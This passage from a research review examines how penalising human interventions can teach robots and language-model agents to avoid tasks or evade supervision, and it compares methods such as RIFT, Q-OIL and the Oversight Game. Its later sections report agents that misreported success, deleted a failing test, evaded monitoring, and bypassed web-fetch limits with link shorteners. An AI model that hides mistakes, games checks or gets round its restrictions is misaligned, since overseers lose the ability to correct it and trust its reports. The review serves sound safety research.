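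As before, φ is the probability of an intervention. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) over the actions that the new policy π chooses. It is zero where π agrees with the prior π₀, and large where π often takes actions that π₀ almost never takes. The weight ω sets how much the divergence counts.

The coffee robot shows the effect. Its supervisor stops it only for rushing, so RLIF scores carrying the cup and waiting at the counter equally. Suppose its prior policy carries the cup 80% of the time, waits 10% and rushes 10%. With γ = 0.9 and ω = 0.001, the scores are:

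| Policy | Intervention penalty | Total divergence | RIFT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0 | 0.22 | −0.0002 |
| Always wait | 0 | 23 | −0.023 |
| Always rush | 1 | 2.3 | −1.002 |

Carrying departs from the prior only once, while waiting departs from it at every step, and this difference breaks the tie in favour of the task. But if the prior waited 80% of the time and carried the cup 10% of the time, waiting forever would have a total divergence of 2.2 and carrying would have 2.3, so the robot would mostly stay at the counter.

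Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT's best policy never has a higher intervention cost than the prior. In practice, the original divergence term made the simulated running robot's performance collapse even without an intervention penalty, so they simplified it to something close to a penalty on the squared distance from the prior's usual action.

RIFT's lead over RLIF was largest when the interventions were uninformative and the prior was good. RIFT still landed the spacecraft in 95% of flights when the program left out 99% of the required stops. Needless stops did more harm, because each one ended the flight and left the learner without data from the rest of it. When 90% of flights would have had a needless stop, RIFT succeeded in 91% and RLIF in 67%. At 99%, the two were about equal, at 61% and 59%.

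The robot could still learn behavior that was not in the prior. In one test, the stop rule applied even at speeds the expert normally used to descend. RIFT learned to approach more slowly and sometimes circled back for a second attempt at landing, which neither the expert nor the prior had done.

RIFT needs a prior that contains information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by training a prior on only the intervention penalty and the entropy bonus. That prior landed in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve on it. If the prior chooses all actions equally often, RIFT's objective reduces to RLIF's.

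RIFT therefore addresses task avoidance if the prior attempts the task. Its effect on attention avoidance depends on ω. In the cup example, the robot causes interventions on 1.8% of its actions in full view and on 1% behind the shelf. If its prior goes behind the shelf for one action in 1,000 and each action is a separate choice, the best policy multiplies the prior's odds of going there by e^(0.008/ω). The robot would then do about three quarters of its work behind the shelf with ω = 0.001, but would go there for only about two actions in 1,000 with ω = 0.01.

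### Rewarding success

A reward for finishing the task directly discourages the robot from standing still. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) use such a reward in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* and drop the intervention penalty. Their system, HIL-SERL, uses RLPD, the learning method behind RLIF, but its reward comes from a program that checks camera images to see whether the task is complete. The robot receives a positive reward if it is and nothing otherwise.

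To train this success classifier, an operator typically steers the robot for about five minutes and collects 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is heading for trouble.

HIL-SERL stores the corrections twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, so the corrections influence training more than their number alone would suggest. The critic scores the corrections by whether they lead to success, so the robot doesn't have to copy them and can find a faster way to do the task.

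On 12 tasks and subtasks, including fitting computer parts and threading a timing belt, HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate. Behavioural cloning on the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%. The robot took 5.4 seconds per attempt with HIL-SERL and 9.6 with behavioural cloning. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. For one task, knocking a block out of a tower with a whip, the operator gave demonstrations but no live corrections.

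HIL-SERL's critic estimates the value of the next state from what the robot's own policy would do there, not from what the human did. Under Langlois and Everitt's classification, HIL-SERL therefore counts as a method that ignores overrides, at least in the idealised case. In practice, rescues can still distort the estimates. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeated long rescues that end in success, because the critic then overestimates the value of the robot's situation and training can become unstable, particularly early on.

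Keeping a penalty for interventions alongside the success reward would weaken this remedy. Suppose each success adds 1 and each intervention subtracts 0.5. An arm that succeeds in 60% of its attempts and causes two interventions per attempt averages 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. It would score higher by staying still, which earns 0 as long as nobody intervenes.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies outcome feedback to a large vision-language-action model built by the company Physical Intelligence. For each attempt, people record whether the robot succeeded. The reward is −1 for every step before the end, 0 at the end of a success, and a large negative number at the end of a failure. A robot that waits therefore loses reward at every step, and if it never finishes the task, it also receives the penalty for failure.

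A second network learns to predict this total from the camera images. If an action leads to a better outcome than the network predicted, by more than a set threshold, the program labels the action "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model then trains on all the actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works on its own, the program supplies the positive label, so the model produces actions like those that were followed by good outcomes.

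Amin and colleagues always give human corrections the positive label, which assumes that the human's action is good. But they don't rely on corrections alone. They point out that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. In their method, corrections mainly repair large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would be slow to find. Some attempts run without a supervisor, so the data also include real failures, which were missing from the critic's data in the Sirius experiments.

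On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. These gains come from the whole method, so we can't tell from them how much the corrections contributed.

Outcome rewards work well against task avoidance. They also reduce attention avoidance when a mistake leaves a visible trace, because a badly folded shirt counts as a failure even if nobody saw the robot fold it. They don't penalize a mistake that doesn't show in the result, or one that the judge wrongly scores as a success. HIL-SERL's classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on test images, but a robot can learn to exploit a judge's remaining errors, as in *CriticHack*, where an arm learned to open the wrong drawer. In π\*0.6, a human's repair can also hide a mistake,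 which may count only as a delay if the attempt then succeeds.

### Limiting what a predicted takeover can change

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a penalty related to takeovers but limits its scope. Its method, WHIRL, trains a robot hand with 16 joints, which an operator can take over by pressing a pedal. A neural network learns to predict the hand's state at the next step, whether the hand will earn the task reward, whether the attempt will end, and whether the operator will have taken over by then.

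The actor, the part of the system that chooses actions, trains partly on this score:

r̂ − α_d · d̂ − α_i · p̂ − α_u · u

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ the predicted chance that the attempt ends, p̂ the predicted chance of a takeover, and u the network's uncertainty about the next state. The takeover weight α_i is 0.4, while success is worth 10 in r̂. Raising the predicted chance of a takeover from 10% to 60% therefore lowers the score by 0.2, and raising the predicted chance of immediate success by two percentage points would offset this.

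The critic isn't trained on p̂. If p̂ were part of the reward, the critic would pass it back to earlier steps, as it does with RLIF's penalty. Yin and colleagues argue that the hand could then avoid even harmless movements towards an object, because the predictor reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger. This is plausible, but their ablation doesn't include a version with a direct penalty. Their design also doesn't make the final policy independent of the operator's habits, because the actor keeps training on the takeover term as long as p̂ differs between actions.

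They compared WHIRL with a similar human-in-the-loop method that had no predictive network. For the final test, they disabled the takeover pedal and counted timeouts as failures:

| Task | Without the predictive network | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick and place | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull a drawer | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
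| Open drawer, place object, close drawer | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

By a two-sided test, only the pick-and-place difference is clearly larger than chance would explain, but all five differences are in the same direction. On the drawer task, the operator's share of control near the end of training was 1.8% with WHIRL and 11.3% without the network, a reduction of 84%. The hand also succeeded more often unaided, so interventions didn't fall because it had stopped attempting the task.

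To test the takeover term by itself, Yin and colleagues set α_i to zero on two tasks. The operator's share of control then took longer to approach zero. But on the drawer task, the full method was briefly worse at first, probably because the predictor had seen too few takeovers. Each result comes from one training run and one operator, who knew which method was running.

The operator took over only when the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip, never because it was idle, so the incentive to attempt the task had to come from the reward and the cloned policy that WHIRL starts with. These address task avoidance but don't solve attention avoidance, because the network learns to predict a low chance of takeover wherever the operator tends to miss mistakes. This gives the actor an incentive to favor those places, though a weaker one than under RLIF, because the critic doesn't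 spread it to earlier steps.

### Giving corrections a bonus

Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, rewards interventions instead of penalizing them, adding a small bonus b to the task reward for every step that the human controls. The bonus is meant to draw the robot towards what people show it without forcing it to copy them, because the researchers had found that people's corrections are often clumsy.

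A bonus for takeovers could easily teach the robot to provoke rescues, which HACO's takeover cost was meant to prevent. Suppose the bonus b is 0.025 per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and the human steers for 20 steps. A single critic that credited all those bonuses to the preceding mistake would raise the mistake's value by about 0.45, nearly half the reward of 1 for finishing the task.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which learn from different targets:

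- the task critic uses r + γQ_task(s′, a′);
- the optimistic critic uses r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′), with b = 0 when the robot is in control.

The robot improves its policy with the optimistic critic. The targets for both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic, which contains no bonuses, so the bonus for a human's correction doesn't carry back to the mistake just before it. A small imitation term also trains the policy to copy the corrections.

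Teegavarapu and colleagues compare one critic with two on a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to all the visited squares and the agent got stuck, whereas with two the values rose steadily towards the goal. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

In the test with four human supervisors, Q-OIL had the highest success rates on both tasks and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HG-DAgger made some progress. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn either task within the budget of at most 12,000 steps. This is consistent with HIL-SERL's earlier results, because longer training can make up for slow learning. In a separate comparison on other tasks, where training took 18,000 to 82,000 steps, HIL-SERL succeeded in 84% of trials.

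Q-OIL also improved a pretrained vision-language-action model on two physical robot arms. With Q-OIL, the model put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials, compared with 0% for a method that combined imitation with the task reward but gave no bonus. It successfully poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of trials with Q-OIL and 30% with the other method, with only ten trials each. The human controlled a smaller share of the training steps with Q-OIL on both tasks (18.1% against 25.2% for the bottle, and 10.7% against 23.8% for the coffee beans).

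Q-OIL's advantage depends partly on how people correct the robot. In simulation, when the supervisor was a policy that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors.

Q-OIL doesn't penalise takeovers, so the robot gains nothing by avoiding the task or hiding from the supervisor. But Q-OIL doesn't help anyone see hidden mistakes, and nothing in the training discourages a mistake that goes unnoticed and doesn't affect the task reward.

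### Replacing the human supervisor with a program

All these methods need a person to watch the robot. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to do most of that work. The program estimates how close the robot is to finishing and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate. If the shortfall persists, the program finds a similar problem in its memory of past attempts and steers the robot towards a promising state that followed that problem. A robot that only waits would therefore trigger an intervention, which makes the program's interventions more informative than those of a supervisor who reacts only to danger.

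On five physical tasks, adding this program to HIL-SERL raised the average success rate from 81% to 88% and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. Deng and colleagues define their overall goal as task reward minus a penalty for each human intervention, so the program is meant to save human effort as well as improve the robot.

The modules of UniIntervene don't change while the robot learns, so they may suit it less well as it improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains the supervising program alongside the robot. A scheduler repeatedly chooses what controls the arm for the next stretch: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers it back to a demonstrated path, or a program that plans grasps and movements from estimated object positions. The scheduler receives a small penalty for using either form of help. The robot's policy learns from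 HIL-SERL's success reward without that penalty, so the penalty gives it no added incentive to avoid help.

This version succeeded in 89.67% of trials, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL, and humans controlled only 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03%. But people and programs together still intervened on 56.04% of steps. Programs had taken over the human's work, and developers who report only human interventions could easily mistake that for the robot becoming nearly independent during training.

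Lin and colleagues periodically pause the automated help to measure what the robot can do alone. The robot passes this test if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it, or if it completes the task. A robot that stays still therefore fails when the path requires movement. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

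A program can supervise without fatigue, but it can miss mistakes that a person would notice. UniIntervene reacts to stalled progress, so it may not intervene if its value estimate rises while the robot does the wrong thing. The probe in UniIntervene++ tracks the gripper's position, so a robot that follows the right path with an empty gripper could pass. Lin and colleagues don't count a passed probe as task success, which limits the effect of such false passes.

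A program trained to supervise the robot can therefore reduce task avoidance and human inattention, but the robot may learn to evade the program instead of human attention. That risk would grow if developers also penalised the robot for triggering the program, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Blocker. People would still need to carry out random audits to find the mistakes that the program misses.

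## What does this suggest for language-model agents?

A language-model agent pursues a goal by issuing commands, for example to edit files, search the web or send messages. People and monitoring programs can interrupt it, and developers can train it on those interruptions. How far the robot findings apply depends on how an interruption affects the agent's reward and how much the agent controls what its supervisor sees.

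### Refusals, halted runs and finished jobs

Many agents ask for approval before running a risky command. If the person refuses, the intervention blocks only that command, and the agent can try something else. An emergency stop halts the whole run. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one it uses in its own testing. When a classifier detects a model trying to escape its test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

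In a takeover, a person does part of the job and then lets the agent continue, and the person's steps can serve as demonstrations. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) contains many examples. It collected 400 web tasks in which agents took 2,748 steps and people took 1,476, about 35% of the total. It also trained language models to predict when the user would intervene, and users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. Depending on its reward, an agent could use the same predictions to ask for help in time or to avoid being stopped.

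People also interrupt agents that have done nothing wrong. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents by adding new user messages partway through a task. If a user asks for a flight to Rome and then decides on Milan, a penalty for every interruption would punish the agent for the user's decision.

### Losing reward by being stopped

Even without an explicit penalty like RLIF's, an agent can lose reward when someone halts its run before the task is finished.

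*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calculates this loss for an agent that can either ask before acting or act without asking. If it asks, the supervisor shuts it down with probability q, and a shutdown is worth 0. If acting has expected value V, asking is worth (1 − q)V, so the agent gains qV by not asking. With V = 0.8 and q = 0.25, the gain is 0.2.

Adding an explicit penalty c for each shutdown to their formula raises the gain from not asking to q(V + c). The penalty matters most when the action is harmful and the task reward already reflects the harm. Suppose q is 0.25 and V is −0.4 because the action often deletes a customer's data. Without a penalty, not asking changes the agent's expected reward by 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.1, so the agent does better by asking. With a penalty of 0.5, the change is 0.25 × (−0.4 + 0.5) = +0.025, so the agent does better by not asking.

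Agents can also learn to invite takeovers. If an agent gets stuck, a person finishes the job, and the program counts the attempt as a success, the agent still earns the full reward. HACO's penalty for takeovers was meant to remove this kind of incentive from simulated cars.

Developers often train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods and a single score for the whole attempt, such as whether the finished code passes its tests. This training only approximates the whole-episode objective under which Langlois and Everitt found an incentive to avoid supervision, so a particular model may not learn to avoid it.

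### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A robot can influence what its supervisor notices by working behind a shelf. A language-model agent can do so through what it reports, since it often writes the report its supervisor reads. Few people read every command an agent runs during a long task, so leaving a mistake out of the report may be enough to hide it.

Such omissions happen in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The study doesn't show that penalties for interventions caused this behavior.

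A language-model agent may also need less practice to learn to evade its monitor. Its instructions may mention that a monitor checks its commands, and its training text contains many descriptions of people hiding mistakes. The Road Runner agent found its Blocker's weakness through long trial and error, but a language model might try to evade its monitor within its first few attempts, and training could then reinforce the evasion.

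But agents don't always behave better when they know they're being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared the safety decisions of six models studied by OpenAI in evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose shifted its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted it substantially in the other.

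This is the opposite of what we would expect from agents that behave well only when watched. It shows that an agent can behave differently when watched and unwatched because it misunderstands the task. It isn't a direct test of attention avoidance, because developers may monitor real use too.

Two things make language-model agents less likely to learn to avoid correction. They start with a strong prior policy, which often includes following instructions and asking about unclear requests. RIFT's results suggest that staying close to a good prior helps when interventions give little information about the task. A program can also check the outcomes of many of their tasks, so an agent gets no reward for doing nothing. This protection is weaker if the agent can alter the check, for example by deleting a failing test.

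### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati leave the original agent unchanged and add a controller that decides when it should defer to a supervisor. At every step, the agent proposes an action, and the controller chooses "play" (go ahead) or "ask" (defer). At the same time, the supervisor chooses "trust" or "oversee". The supervisor can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the controller asks and the supervisor oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. Unlike the safety driver in a car, this supervisor can't stop an agent that doesn't ask.

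Both players receive the same reward:

R = −λ · [the action is unsafe] − c_ask · [the controller asks] − c_over · [the supervisor oversees]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The penalties c_ask and c_over discourage needless checking, and λ is the penalty for an unsafe action. Unlike RLIF's penalty, λ applies even if no one notices the action.

By their first theorem, if the controller gains by switching from "ask" to "play" in some state, the human doesn't lose. The theorem assumes a Markov potential game, in which one shared function captures what each player gains by changing its own policy. It also assumes that the part of the human's value outside this function doesn't fall when the controller asks less. Identical rewards satisfy both assumptions, but then the theorem is almost trivial, because whatever benefits one player benefits the other equally.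 The hard part is giving a real agent a reward that matches the human's interests.

Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker version for rewards that only approximately match. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the controller stops asking in one state. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40 points. An intervention penalty applied only to the agent's reward would create such a difference.

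A second theorem concerns pairs of policies that never lead to an unsafe action. If any such pair exists, the one with the lowest oversight cost is stable, in the sense that neither player can lower the cost alone without risking an unsafe action. To obtain this result from a finite penalty instead of a strict ban, λ must exceed

(c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

where η is the lowest probability of a violation under any policy that isn't perfectly safe. With both costs at 0.1, γ at 0.99 and η at 0.5, λ has to be above 40. But if policies can choose at random, violations can be arbitrarily rare without being impossible, so there may be no such minimum. Language models normally do choose partly at random.

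### Two language models learn when to check

For their main experiment, Overman and Bayati used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which assistants work with email, payment services and other tools. They had Claude Opus 4.5 turn each scenario into a map of about ten possible situations, typically with two risky decisions.

In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. It isn't clear which emails count as invitations, and a wrong guess carries an 80% chance of losing 40 points. The user also gives no end time, which creates a 75% chance of losing another 40. Asking and overseeing each subtract 3 points, completing the task adds 30, and stopping it because of a risk adds 6.

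| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask or oversee | −32 |
| Always ask and oversee | about −18 |
| Ask and oversee only at the two risky decisions | about +12 |

The last figure follows from the stated rewards and costs. The paper gives about +21, apparently because it leaves out the interaction costs.

Overman and Bayati then trained two versions of the language model Qwen3-30B, one as the controller and the other as the "human" supervisor. Each version learned separately and answered with one word per step. The researchers used 114 scenarios for training and the other 30 for testing. Averaged over ten runs, the test reward rose from about −20 to +8.4.

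| Behaviour | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Controller asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% |
| Supervisor oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Controller asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Supervisor oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

The controller already asked at most risky steps early on, probably in part because it was instructed to ask when a task was ambiguous or an action could be risky. Training made it ask more reliably at risky steps and removed most of its needless questions. On a ten-step task with two risky steps, it would go from asking at about 53% of steps to about 23%. In this case, less human involvement went with fewer mistakes.

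The set-up gave the controller little chance to do anything else, though. It couldn't hide an action or write a misleading report. Training also credited each decision with only that step's reward, not the episode's total, so the controller had little reason to choose earlier steps to avoid a later check.

Penalizing violations that nobody notices also matters. At the step with the missing end time, acting without oversight loses an average of 0.75 × 40 = 30 points, while asking and overseeing together lose 6. If the penalty applied only to noticed violations, the two players would score higher without oversight whenever people noticed fewer than 20% of violations.

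The supervisor was a language model, so it did not tire or become complacent. It also used the same underlying model as the controller, which may have made the two more likely to agree. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

### Teaching agents to ask for help

Most related studies train agents on when to ask a question, not on being stopped. Answering a question takes a person's time, as intervening does, so a penalty for asking can work like a penalty for interventions. If the penalty is too high, the agent guesses instead of asking.

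Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, measured this trade-off on simulated household tasks. A small language model did the work, and a second model decided when to call in a stronger one. Success earned 1 point and each request cost r. They calculated the best decisions for a given r from recorded attempts, then trained the second model to copy those decisions. On the harder set of tasks, the results were as follows:

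| Help | Requests per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.0% |
| High price | 0.4 | 47.5% |
| Medium price | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Low price | 2.2 | 60.0% |
| At every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |

With the medium penalty for asking, one well-timed request per task helped almost as much as getting help at every step. A simpler rule, which asked whenever the chance of success looked low, also made one request per task but succeeded on only 42.5% of tasks. The high penalty reduced both requests and success. Min and colleagues attribute about 75% of the failures at that penalty to invalid actions by the small model, so the penalty may not explain the whole drop. The test had only 40 tasks, and the help came from another model, not from people.

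A better reward distinguishes necessary questions from needless ones. *PACT* (2026), which trains a language model to decide when a household assistant should ask, uses these values, where c is the cost of a question:

| | Help is needed | Help isn't needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 − c | −c |
| Don't ask | −1 | 1 |

If the chance that help is needed is p, asking is worth p − c on average and not asking is worth 1 − 2p, so asking is better when p > (1 + c)/3. With c = 0.2, the model should ask when its estimated chance of needing help exceeds 40%. This only works if the program can determine afterwards whether help was needed, even when the model didn't ask and nobody noticed the mistake.

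For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks with that knowledge included. Annotators removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each task, and the agent could recover them only by asking the right questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information but 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. The other models tested, all since superseded, had similar trouble.

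Trinh and colleagues score questions by combining precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that the questions resolve. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. An agent that never asks has a recall of zero. When the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on this score, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and databases. They conclude that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone.

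Rewarding an agent only for finishing a task can't reliably teach it when to ask a question, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sensible question. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) tries to avoid training on attempts that scored well by guessing. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards useful clarifying questions, and its trained model had a success rate 80% higher than the base model's, with shorter conversations.

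*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) argues that common training methods often encourage agents to finish tasks alone when they should leave important decisions to people. Its method trains a coding assistant to increase what the human can achieve. Simulated programmers' success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one trained by imitation.

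These experiments show that developers can train agents to ask at better times. None of them tested whether penalising an agent for being stopped by a person makes it hide more of its mistakes.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Some deployed agents get around limits people have set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude reached data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to bypass limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

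These cases don't show that an intervention penalty taught Claude to work around restrictions. Rewarding an agent for completing tasks could have the same effect, because restrictions can get in the way of completing them. Working around a restriction is also different from hiding that it happened. In a September 2026 assessment of separate cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had taken misaligned actions but had never tried to conceal the evidence, and had sometimes tried to stop the task.

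### Competence or evasion?

On the optimistic view, training on interventions mainly teaches competence. People usually stop an agent for a reason, a capable model can work out the reason, and the easiest way to avoid being stopped again is to do the job properly. The question-asking studies support part of this view, since their models got better at the task as well as at asking questions.

On the pessimistic view, a model that can infer why people stop it may also infer when they won't, and a penalty for being stopped rewards using both kinds of knowledge. Langlois and Everitt's analysis supports the existence of this incentive, and Zhang's sessions show that current agents can behave this way.

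A thorough audit of the agent's commands could show whether it has learned to make fewer mistakes or to avoid being corrected. Suppose that before training, supervisors stop 40 of every 1,000 commands, and auditors find that 50 should have been stopped. After training, supervisors stop only 10. If auditors find about 12 bad commands, supervisors are still catching around 80% of them, and the agent has become more competent. If auditors find 45, the agent is making almost as many mistakes as before, and supervisors are catching only 22% of them.

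The second result would be evidence of evasion only if the supervisors had stayed just as attentive and a similar agent trained without the penalty showed no such drop. To rule out task avoidance, auditors would also have to count the jobs the agent declined or handed back.
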